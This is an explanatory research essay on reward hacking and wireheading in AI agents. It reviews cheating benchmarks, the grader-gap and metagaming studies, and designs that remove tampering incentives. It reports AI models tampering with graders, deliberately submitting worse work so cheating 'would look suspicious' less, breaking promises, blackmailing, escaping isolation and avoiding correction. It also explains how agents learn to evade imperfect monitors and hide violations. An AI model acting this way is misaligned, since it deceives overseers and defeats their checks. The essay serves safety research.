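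The benchmark counts gaming and tampering together, along with some behavior that is neither. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. It satisfied the literal request and did not tamper with the measurement of free space.

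The low rates are recent. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set of software tasks. Earlier that year, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its runs on tasks from an early version of another benchmark. These tests differ from Gray Swan's, so comparing the results doesn't directly establish a trend. If the improvement is real, though, it happened within months, as models were becoming more capable.

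### Does tampering rise with capability?

A fair test of the argument that limited capability has hidden wireheading needs tasks that strong and weak models solve honestly at the same rate. Impossible tasks meet this requirement because no model can pass them without cheating, so r is about zero for all models. A model that cared only about passing would cheat on these tasks whenever cheating had any chance of success.

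ImpossibleBench, whose design Vaid followed, uses tasks of this kind. Rogero reports that cheating on it generally rose with capability, except among Claude models. On Anthropic's own impossible coding problems, the cheating rate was 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for the later Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the company's results. When the models were told not to hack, the rates were 37.5% and 20.0%. On tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, the older model cheated more often with such an instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%), while the newer model cheated less often with it (3.8%) than without it (13.3%).

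The coding-software company Cursor studied models on solvable tasks. According to an automated audit of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 Max runs, the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of its successes. Rogero reports that Cursor also found more hacking in more capable models, though this time GPT models were the exception.

| Comparison | Kind of hacking | Could models pass honestly? | Change with capability |
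|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, o1-preview and o3 | Close to tampering | No | Rose |
| ImpossibleBench | Not separated | No | Rose, except in Claude models |
| Anthropic's impossible tasks | Not separated | No | Fell |
| Cursor | Mostly looking up answers | Yes | Rose, except in GPT models |
| *SpecBench* | Not separated | Yes | Fell |
| Gray Swan | Mixed | Yes | Low in the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models |

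The chess result comes closest to testing tampering with access held constant, and it supports the argument. But it compares only two models, both now old, and counts attempts for one and hacks for the other. No study in the table counts clear tampering separately across a range of models, so these studies don't show whether tampering rises with capability.

Results on impossible tasks count against a simpler version of the argument, in which capability alone determines how often a model cheats. Models that are well able to cheat often decline to, and Claude Opus 5.5 declined every time in Vaid's experiments. The exceptions are also more closely related to the developer than to the model's level of skill. Developers train their models against cheating with different methods and varying success, so comparing released models measures the effects of both this training and capability. Separating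 the two would require models of different sizes that had received the same training, including training against hacks.

Capability has a clearer effect on what a hack can achieve. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, observe that hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have improved, and Wang and colleagues describe how hacks escalate from flattering a judge to altering its surroundings. The agents of July 2026 could coordinate for days and break into real companies, which no model of 2024 could have done. A developer could therefore see the rate of cheating fall while the worst case became more serious.

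Low rates of cheating may also be misleading if models recognise the tests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then tried to find and decode the answers. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen. A model that can identify a benchmark to cheat on it might also recognise a test for cheating and behave well during it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a model might still recognise the kind of situation they present.

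## Whether trained models pursue reward itself

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is responding to how it expects others to judge it. The argument about wireheading depends on the stronger claim that reinforcement learning produces agents that aim at reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed this claim in 2022, arguing that reward shapes a policy's behaviour but does not normally become its goal. If he is right, most trained models would have no particular reason to take control of their reward channels.

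### A perfect score without any idea of reward

Suppose a small network receives a picture of a floor square and chooses whether to vacuum it or move on. At first it does each half the time. Its designers reward it for vacuuming dirty squares and for leaving clean ones. If each reward doubles the odds that the network repeats that choice on similar squares, then after ten rewards for vacuuming, the odds that it vacuums a dirty square are 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Ten rewards for moving on make it just as reliable on clean squares.

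The network took in pictures and produced choices. A separate algorithm used the reward to adjust the weights, so the reward itself never entered the network. *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, an online essay, compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding those that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever received a biscuit.

A network that has only learned to connect dirt with vacuuming would ignore a button that sets the reward to its maximum, whereas a network that worked out what would earn the most reward and did that would press it. If there was no button during training, both networks earned the same reward on every square, so training could not have favoured either.

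Turner had in mind policy-gradient methods, in which the network outputs a probability for each action and training adjusts those probabilities. Developers commonly train language models this way. Osei's cleaning robot is a less clear case, because its network estimates how much reward to expect from each action, but it too would have to press the button to learn what the button does.

Turner also rejected the idea that selecting for high reward must produce an agent that wants reward. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but few people make having descendants their main aim. Training favours anything that reliably goes with reward, so if every rewarded square was dirty, it favours an interest in dirt as strongly as an interest in reward.

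An agent that has come to value clean floors might even defend that goal, like the clever agent that Tomasik expected to refuse. It could understand that being rewarded for pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of cleaning, and so leave the button alone.

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, suggested an argument specific to wireheading. He thought a model would wirehead only if it learned to value the transistors that store its reward, which seemed to him very unlikely in any natural environment. Byrnes's robot fits this view, since it values the button being pressed but not the wire behind it.

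Hubinger's argument is less reassuring than it seems, because a model can tamper even if its goal has nothing to do with transistors. Suppose a model has learned the goal of making its tests pass. If passing a test it has rewritten counts toward that goal as much as passing any other, the model can achieve the goal by editing the test file.

### Why language models may be different

Turner originally gave another reason to doubt that trained models pursue reward. Early in training, an agent knows nothing about reward, so training cannot reinforce thoughts about it, and by the time the agent learns what reward is, it already has other goals. Language models, however, have read about graders before their reinforcement learning begins. If a model considers what the grader will reward and this leads to a high-scoring answer, training can reinforce that way of thinking along with the answer.

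In 2025 Turner accepted this point and withdrew the argument. He now considers reward-maximising models more likely than he did before, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one spontaneously. He said a model would prove him wrong if, in more than 70% of clear choices across varied settings, it influenced the reward signal itself to raise it instead of completing the task.

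Turner cites the experiment by Denison and colleagues as evidence for his view. They trained a Claude model on a series of lesser hacks, and it then rewrote its own reward function in well under 1% of trials. Turner expected a low rate, but the rate doesn't show why the model left the function alone in the other trials.

Others think Turner's argument covers too few systems. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about the dispute, the writer Gwern argued that many kinds of reinforcement-learning algorithms do aim at reward. A planner that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is designed to do so. Model-free training might also produce a network that plans internally, if planning gets more reward than acting from habit.

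Defenders of the premise can also point out that real graders have flaws. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 training tasks, only a hack earns the reward. A policy that always does what the designers intended earns 950, while one that works out what each grader rewards earns 1,000, so training favours the second policy. But a third policy could also earn 1,000 by doing the intended work on 950 tasks and using a separate learned trick on each of the other 50. This policy does not generally try to work out what graders reward, and it would do no harm where its tricks do not apply.

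So the scores can show that training favours hacking without showing what kind of policy is hacking. There may also be more candidates than these. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take seriously a wider class of agents with similar motives, which pose different risks from an agent that wants high reward on its current task.

### The grader gap

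When a grader rewards what developers intend, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that follows the developers' intent. Højmark and colleagues told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader, so that it appeared to reward something different from what the developer wanted.

The obvious way to change the belief is to state it in the prompt, but capable models may suspect a test. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 concluded that a conflict between a grader and a user was a test, and wrote its code the way the user wanted. A reward-seeker might do the same if it thought the real grader was checking its loyalty to users.

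Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the belief into the model. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a fictional world where a grader at OpenAI rewards a certain style of code. The documents describe what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond to it, because a model trained on such descriptions could simply imitate the response.

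One false belief is not enough, however. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers found this happening in early experiments. Their solution was to train two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents say that the grader prefers a feature f and that another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the measure is

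grader gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

where R is the share of a copy's answers that contain f. For example, f could be the use of double quotation marks in code, where single ones work equally well. Some invented rates show how the measure behaves:

| What the model follows | Rate of f when the grader prefers f | Rate of f when the users prefer f | Grader gap |
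|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Mostly the users | 35% | 75% | −40 points |
| Its own habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A strong habit affects both copies equally, so it cancels out, but it can still hide a real effect by pushing both rates so close to 0% or 100% that they can't differ much. Højmark and colleagues therefore mostly report the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two copies' odds. Rates of 80% and 30% give a log-odds gap of about 2.2, while rates of 99% and 91%, only 8 points apart, give about 2.3.

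### What training did to o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability. The checkpoints had received no safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three harmless choices of coding style, two directions of preference, and six pairings of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that served as a control.

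The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. Pairings without the grader changed much less, so the model had not just become more obedient to anyone its training documents described. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two, and in one case (grader against users, on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma) the gap more likely shrank.

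The late checkpoint also recalled the documents more often in its written reasoning, which alone could have widened the gap. Højmark and colleagues checked this by counting only the answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. However, this check used few answers, keeping at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on the ten tests they had added to the original four.

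Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers ran the same comparison with honesty. In one test, a model can finish a coding task only with an editing tool that requires administrator rights. To get those rights, the model must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

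| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so they account for little of the 87%. They had a large effect in the other direction. Once the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always kept its word, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. A second test, in which a model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

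### Does the measure work?

To check their method on models with known aims, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. It failed for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers blame that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the gap had moved towards users on every test.

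Redwood Research provided a more independent check with two models it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to alter the test files. Højmark and colleagues report that, on one of the style choices, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5.

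These two models also show that the gap does not measure tampering. After training on the documents, the gpt-oss-120b hacker edited the test file in only 2% of runs, the same as the ordinary version. It passed an impossible test more often (39% against 16%), but mostly by writing code that recognised the test's input, which games the test without tampering with it. The Kimi hacker had a far smaller gap but edited the file in 13% of runs.

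### What the grader gap leaves open

The results count against a strong reading of Turner's objection, on which trained models have no use for the idea of a grader. Late o3 checkpoints plainly used that idea, and their behaviour changed with it. But the results do not meet Turner's own condition for being wrong, because choosing the quotation marks that a grader rewards is very different from taking control of the grader. A model could pursue a good mark from a grader that it would never interfere with.

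The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for itself from one that pursues it as a means to something else. One model might seek high marks for their own sake, while another seeks them to avoid retraining that might change its goals. Both do what the grader rewards for as long as the grader has power over them. If they learned that marks no longer had consequences, the first would keep seeking them, while the second would pursue its other goals instead. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both.

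The trend also comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. If the method finds no gap in a new model, that may be because training on the documents did not work. The researchers had to revise their recipe many times to get reliable results.

Readers of the forum post by Højmark and colleagues raised two further doubts. One was whether the documents were equally believable for every authority. A document saying that an automated grader checks quotation marks may be more believable to a model than one saying that OpenAI's leadership has a policy on them. The researchers had asked checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed, and the ratings fell slightly and about equally for all authorities as training went on. They consider this weak evidence. The objection also doesn't apply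 well to the honesty test, where the leadership's supposed preference was plausible.

The other doubt was whether false documents would keep fooling more capable models. One of the researchers replied that they might not, because a model with a more coherent picture of the world could notice that the new facts do not fit.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an online essay, makes a different criticism. It argues that many of the faults users complain about are reflexes instilled by reward rather than flexible attempts to get it. Claude Opus, for instance, will agree that a user dislikes exaggerated reports of success and then keep exaggerating. An agent trying to please the user, or even to please a careless judge, would adapt.

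In a reply to the essay, a co-author of the grader-gap study said the study shows models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. The essay's writer already accepted this, and was arguing that models behave differently in different contexts. The two positions are compatible. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and expected it to be strongest in coding, where developers train models most heavily.

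### Reasoning about oversight

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of "metagaming", which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task describes. For example, a model asked to fix some code might wonder whether hidden tests will run after it submits. Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model can think about its overseers and then ignore them.

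During this run, the model went from remarking that a task looked like a test of alignment in 2% of samples on alignment tests to 20.6%, though the run included no alignment training. These remarks stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the rise, since metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

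Later training, including safety training, had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming at the end of capability training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that cannot be done | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

On the log test, misbehaviour also fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned to stop writing such thoughts down. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

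The online essay on graded episodes also attacks the concept of metagaming. It argues that a model receives only text and that any capable model will consider where the text came from, so it makes little sense to fault it for stepping outside a "story" that exists in the experimenter's mind. A co-author of the metagaming study conceded that the definition is loose but defended the examples, in which a model reasons about monitors and rewards that the task never mentions. The reply seems fair, if limited. OpenAI had itself said that metagaming is not inherently harmful, and its rise is worth knowing about whatever one calls it.

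Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report published with the model, describes a monitor that reads the network's internal activity. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model internally distinguishes environments that are easier to hack from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training.

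Anthropic also tested whether grader awareness has any effect in Fable 5. Its researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with the grader while the model worked, and the model's behaviour and reward both changed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe these as findings about grader awareness and not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

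### When cheating falls and reward-seeking rises

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely cheat on Gray Swan's benchmark, but this doesn't rule out reward-seeking, which can increase while visible cheating stays rare. In the part of the o3 run that OpenAI studied, successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training environments. Over the same run, metagaming rose and the model became more responsive to its beliefs about the grader.

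Suppose two models each cheat on 10 of 1,000 test tasks. The first cheats on 1% of tasks in any setting. The second cheats whenever it predicts that nobody will check, and it predicts this on 1% of the test tasks. If it predicts this on 30% of tasks in ordinary use, it will cheat on 30% of them. The test gives both models the same score, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not distinguish them.

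A reward-seeker may also hide its cheating. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A benchmark that flags implausibly good results would have missed this.

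Some evidence supports a more hopeful reading. According to passages of the Fable 5 card quoted in the discussion of the Højmark and colleagues post, suppressing grader awareness mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. If the model had been behaving well mainly because it expected a grader, it should have behaved worse when that expectation was suppressed. But the method may not have removed the expectation completely, and the card covers only one family of models.

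Running the contrastive test on the models that now cheat least would be more direct. Højmark and colleagues tested o3 checkpoints, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, but not GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. If either model stayed honest after learning that its grader rewarded cheating, its low cheating rate would be much more reassuring.

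## Barriers around the reward signal, and designs that remove the motive

Developers can protect a grader without knowing whether a model pursues reward. They can put the grader out of reach, as the skull does for the human reward system, or penalise interference with it. In the takeover inequality, these measures lower the chance of success or lengthen the preparation, but an agent that gets past them still gains from taking over the grader. Other designs change the agent's goal so that taking over the grader does not help achieve it.

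### Walls and their limits

Lenat repaired Eurisko with a simple barrier, a layer of code that the program's rules could not edit. Yampolskiy noted that evolution also tends to leave some critical regions of the human genome unchanged. For a coding model, a developer can run the final tests on a separate computer, using a copy of the tests that the model never had permission to change. The model can still rewrite its own copy, but doing so no longer affects its score.

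In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat isolation as a problem of computer security. They think many reinforcement learners already have a secure reward channel, because their actions cannot reach the machines that calculate the reward. Isolation is harder when the task involves the source of reward. A personal assistant, for example, has to talk to the person who rates it, whereas a robot that stacks boxes need not influence its supervisor. The size of an agent's actions also matters, because an agent that can instruct another program with one action may be able to tamper with its reward in a single step.

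Yampolskiy predicted that a superintelligent agent would break through barriers around its reward signal or use a third party to get around them. He also considered a reward function that resets itself shortly after any edit, but pointed out that the agent could keep making temporary edits. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tim Tyler objected to putting the barrier inside the agent's mind, because an agent that felt revulsion at the thought of modifying its own goals would have a motive to hire someone else to do it.

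These arguments assume an agent far more capable than its guards but leave open how large the gap has to be. Everitt and colleagues say only that they do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents improve. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI fits this more cautious view, since the agents escaped their isolated environment but did not change its graders' logs, as far as OpenAI observed. OpenAI tightened its containment later that year, which makes escape harder but does not change what an agent would try to do once out.

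### Penalties from an imperfect monitor

A developer can also let the agent reach its reward channel and penalise it for interfering. In Metoyer's experiment, a small penalty for pressing the tampering button restored normal learning. However, that penalty applied to every press, and real monitors miss some tampering.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested a monitor that an agent could learn to evade. The experiments used REALab, a simulation in which an agent walks around a room collecting apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor stores the agent's reward, so the agent can change its reward by moving a block. An ordinary learner tampered in 78% of episodes.

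The researchers then trained a network to detect tampering. The network's estimated probability of tampering set the size of a penalty, and the episode ended if the estimate passed 50%. The detector caught all tampering by an unfamiliar agent. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to spin between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. Its overall tampering rate was 84%, up from 78%. The increase means little because results for ordinary learners varied by 20 points between runs, but the detector clearly did not stop the tampering.

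*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentive behind such failures. An agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule adds 0.4 to its reward and the penalty for being caught is 2, a violation raises its expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. If training improves the agent's evasion until the monitor catches 10% of violations instead of 50%, the expected penalty falls from 1 to 0.2, which is less than the 0.4 gain.

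More training can therefore make an agent less safe, even when the rule and the penalty stay the same. Baum argues that the agent may come to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around, when it should treat them as evidence of what people want. Separate alignment training may not correct this, because an agent that can recognise such training can learn to respect the rules only during that training.

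Penalties may work well on some tasks but lead systems to hide their cheating on others. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models this for tasks that a system can solve and tasks that it cannot. In an example with invented numbers, a completed task is worth 1, and effort subtracts 0.3 for honest work, 0.05 for cheating, and another 0.1 for hiding the cheat. The monitor catches 90% of open cheats and 20% of hidden ones, and a detected cheat earns nothing.

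| Behaviour | Value without a monitor | Value with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Admitting that a task is impossible | 0 | 0 |

The monitor makes honest work the best choice on solvable tasks, but on impossible tasks it changes the best choice from open cheating to hidden cheating. The developer therefore sees much less cheating, partly because some of it is now hidden.

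Rewarding the model for admitting that a task is impossible would help, but in this example the reward has to exceed 0.65. If honest work took effort equivalent to 0.4 of reward, it would be worth only 0.60, and the model would do better to call solvable tasks impossible. The developer would then have to check the model's reports as well. *Fixed or just hidden?* finds that the necessary reward for admitting this approaches the full reward for a task as cheating and hiding become easy and detection becomes unlikely.

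### Larger penalties and rarer audits

GRPO, a common training method, partly cancels the effect of raising the penalty for breaking a rule. It compares a group of attempts at the same task and rescales their rewards according to how widely they vary. If seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the other breaks a rule and earns −1, the violation counts as −2.65 after rescaling and each of the others as 0.38. The rescaled values would be exactly the same if the violation had earned −100.

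*TAP* (2026) tested this by multiplying negative rewards by 4 or 8. Even where violations became rarer, agents did not check more carefully before acting. The penalty also had no effect on groups in which nothing went wrong, and the agent kept learning from these that checking was wasted effort. The study covers careless actions rather than tampering, but the rescaling works the same way for both.

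Results can also vary by chance. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that a direct penalty kept hacking low in two training runs but failed in a third that differed only in its random seed. Reward shaping, which builds the monitor's output into the reward, worked in all three, but three runs are too few to show that it is dependable.

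The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, are more hopeful about large penalties. In the standard economic theory of law enforcement, people obey a rule when the expected punishment exceeds what they would gain by breaking it. Punishments for people have limits, since nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, but a developer can set a machine's penalty at any number. If a violation gains 0.4 and the developer audits 1% of runs, any penalty above 40 makes the expected punishment larger than the gain.

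This works only if the agent cannot erase the evidence or learn beforehand which runs the developer will audit. Gans and Holden conclude that if the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to make the violation less advantageous, for example by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder. They also find that under stronger auditing, the remaining violations are better hidden. Their theory assumes that the agent receives the full penalty, but GRPO would cancel much of a penalty of 40.

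Audits can also be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and alters the program that values its assets. The firm believes it owns $1 million of assets that would sell for $10. Selling everything would expose the error, but doing so regularly would lose the firm a lot of money.

The prospect of an audit can change how current models behave. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* describes an experiment in which the instructions to three frontier models stated the probability of an audit, from 0 to 95%. The rate of blackmail fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose. This is useful to developers who do carry out audits, but it also suggests that the models would behave worse if they concluded that nobody was checking.

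When a monitor detects a hack during training, Hu and colleagues' method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters instead of penalising the model. The developers delete these parameters afterwards. In the experiments, deleting them could also prevent hacks that the monitor had missed. Like giving a model permission to hack, the method targets what the model learns from a hack rather than trying to ensure that no hack increases reward. The researchers have so far tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

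### Agents that judge changes by their present goals

An alternative to guarding the reward channel is to design an agent with no motive to take it over. Steve Omohundro, who studies self-improving systems, gave the example of a chess program whose goal is to win as many games as possible over its lifetime. The program counts its wins in memory and could simply raise the counter. In an explanation quoted by Yampolskiy, Omohundro says the program would not do this because it predicts that a version of itself that did would spend its time raising the counter and win fewer games. That would be a bad result under its present goal, so the program would even work to prevent it.

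An agent that judges plans by its present goals tends to reject changes to those goals, which is called goal preservation. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not now want people to die.

Daniel Dewey described a general design of this kind in 2011. His observation-utility agent has a function that scores whole histories of what the agent has seen and done. The agent can rewrite this function, but it uses its current one to decide whether to do so. False sensor readings are harder to rule out. Dewey argued that the history would contain evidence of the tampering, so a well-designed function would discount readings from those sensors. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also scored its observations, but it used the delusion box because nothing in its goal discounted observations it had faked.

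Hibbard proposed giving the agent a model-based utility function, which scores the state of the world that the agent infers from its observations. Such an agent gains nothing by faking its observations, like a chess agent that scores positions on the board instead of its reward signal. Hibbard compared this to his own choice to avoid methamphetamine. He could predict that the drug would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, both of which he cares about now.

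Such an agent needs an accurate model of the world. Hibbard replied that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This is true, but an agent with an accurate model can still have the wrong goal. Tyler imagines a superintelligence whose task is to cool the planet. If its goal is defined by the readings of a set of thermometers, it can achieve that goal by putting the thermometers in liquid nitrogen.

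Goal preservation does not prevent wireheading if the goal is the reward signal itself. A chess program whose goal is a high number in a counter will raise the counter and resist attempts to change its goal to winning at chess. Designers therefore have to define goals in terms of the state of the world, such as the planet's temperature or a win at chess, and nobody knows how to do this in general. Hibbard acknowledged that his approach gives no simple mathematical expression for the goal.

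### Current-reward-function optimisation

Everitt and colleagues worked out how a reinforcement learner could use the same principle. An ordinary learner counts each future reward as it expects to receive it. If it plans to alter its reward function, it counts the rewards that the altered function would give. Current-reward-function optimisation changes this part of the calculation. At each step, the agent:

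1. predicts the states of the world that would follow from each plan, including plans that alter its reward function;
2. scores all of those states with the reward function it has now;
3. takes the first action of the plan with the highest score;
4. repeats the process at the next step, with whatever reward function it has by then.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the idea in 2007 for programs that can rewrite all of their own code.

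Everitt and colleagues use a running example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The agent earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock there. It can also step on a tile that changes the reward for each rock from −1 to +1. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, two of its plans score as follows.

| Plan | Final contents of the goal area | Score by the present function | Score by the altered function |
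|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Alter the function, then bring everything | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | −1 | 3 |

An ordinary learner expects a reward of 1 from the first plan and 3 from the second, so it alters its reward function. A current-reward-function agent scores both plans with its present function, which gives 1 for the first and −1 for the second, so it does not alter the function. Greater capability does not change the comparison, because such an agent would still score the result at −1 even if it could alter its function instantly and without fail.

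The same reasoning can make an agent resist correction. Suppose the designers mistakenly made the original function reward rocks and penalise diamonds. A user on the grid will correct the function if the agent walks past. If the agent foresees that the correction would make it stop collecting rocks, it will avoid the user and keep collecting them, because stopping would score worse under its current function.

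To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues describe a version that plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions, even if that function will be changed. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds. It may waste effort, for instance by pushing rocks into the goal area and later having to remove them. It also does not try to protect its reward function from accidents. Designers have to decide whether they are more worried about accidental changes or about an agent they cannot correct.

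The result also depends on assumptions about the reward function, including that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can inspect the function, the agent may want to change it to influence them, perhaps to convince them that it will cooperate.

This kind of agent also needs an explicit reward function that it can apply to imagined futures. Language models trained with policy gradients don't normally choose their actions this way, and the training algorithm changes them without checking the changes against their goals. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, adapt the principle to learners that estimate the value of actions. Before learning from an experience, the agent forecasts how it would develop with and without that experience and compares the two by its current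 values. It could therefore discover a way to tamper by chance and still decline to learn the habit, which an ordinary learner cannot do.

### Would one mistake be enough?

Yampolskiy doubted that goal preservation could be reliable. He imagined an agent that correctly predicts the consequences of changing its reward function 99% of the time. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, he concluded that it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

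The calculation treats every decision as being about whether to change the reward function, but hardly any would be. It also treats every mistake as an unsafe change, but some mistakes would be to reject a harmless change, and these leave the goal as it was. An agent that rejected all changes to its reward function could make trillions of other decisions without running this risk.

A weaker form of the argument is sound. If an agent accepts 100 changes to itself, each with an independent 1% chance of corrupting its goal, the chance that the goal survives them all is 37%. With a risk of one in a million per change, the chance is 99.99%. The more changes an agent makes, the lower the risk per change must be for it to keep its goal. An agent that wants to keep its goal may still lose it if it cannot predict what a change will do.

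Yampolskiy also raised the possibility that an agent that fully understood its own design might decide its real purpose was to fulfil goals in general, and so adopt an easier one. This second possibility is less convincing, because an agent that judges plans by its present goal assigns no value to fulfilling a different goal, however easy.

### False inputs

An agent can feed its reward function false information without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, Everitt and colleagues base the reward on the diamonds that the agent sees in the goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and it can add fake diamonds to its view. With four fakes in place, it sees four diamonds wherever it looks. Its current reward function gives this view the maximum score, so current-reward-function optimisation does not discourage the agent from adding them.

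Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's remedy and calculate the reward from what the agent believes. An agent that taped the pictures to its own camera knows there are no diamonds behind them, so it earns nothing. This removes the motive only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly. Inside a machine, a belief is a list of numbers whose meaning can change with further training. The pair (0.9, 0.1) might go from meaning 90% confidence that a diamond is present to meaning 10%. If the reward function misreads some beliefs, the agent can earn reward by getting itself into those belief states. Everitt and colleagues leave it to future experiments to find out whether training can make an agent's beliefs easy to read.

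### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

Another approach is to design training so that, even if the agent can corrupt its feedback, the corruption does not reward the action that caused it. Ordinary training scores the action the agent has just taken, so it reinforces any tampering that raised the score.

Uesato and colleagues separate the action taken from the action scored. At each step, the agent's policy chooses one action to take and, independently, a second action to ask a supervisor about. Training uses only the supervisor's score for the second action. The supervisor scores how good that action would be in the long run, so the agent can learn with a discount factor of 0.

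For example, a supervisor might score honest work 1 and tampering 0, while tampering adds 10 to any score that arrives during the same step.

| Action taken | Score when the agent asks about work | Score when the agent asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary learner is scored only on the action it takes, so it compares 1 for work with 10 for tampering and learns to tamper. When the action to be scored is chosen separately from the action taken, work scores 1 more than tampering whichever action the agent takes, so on average training favours work. Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds the same amount to every score, however large, and the supervisor does not have to notice the tampering.

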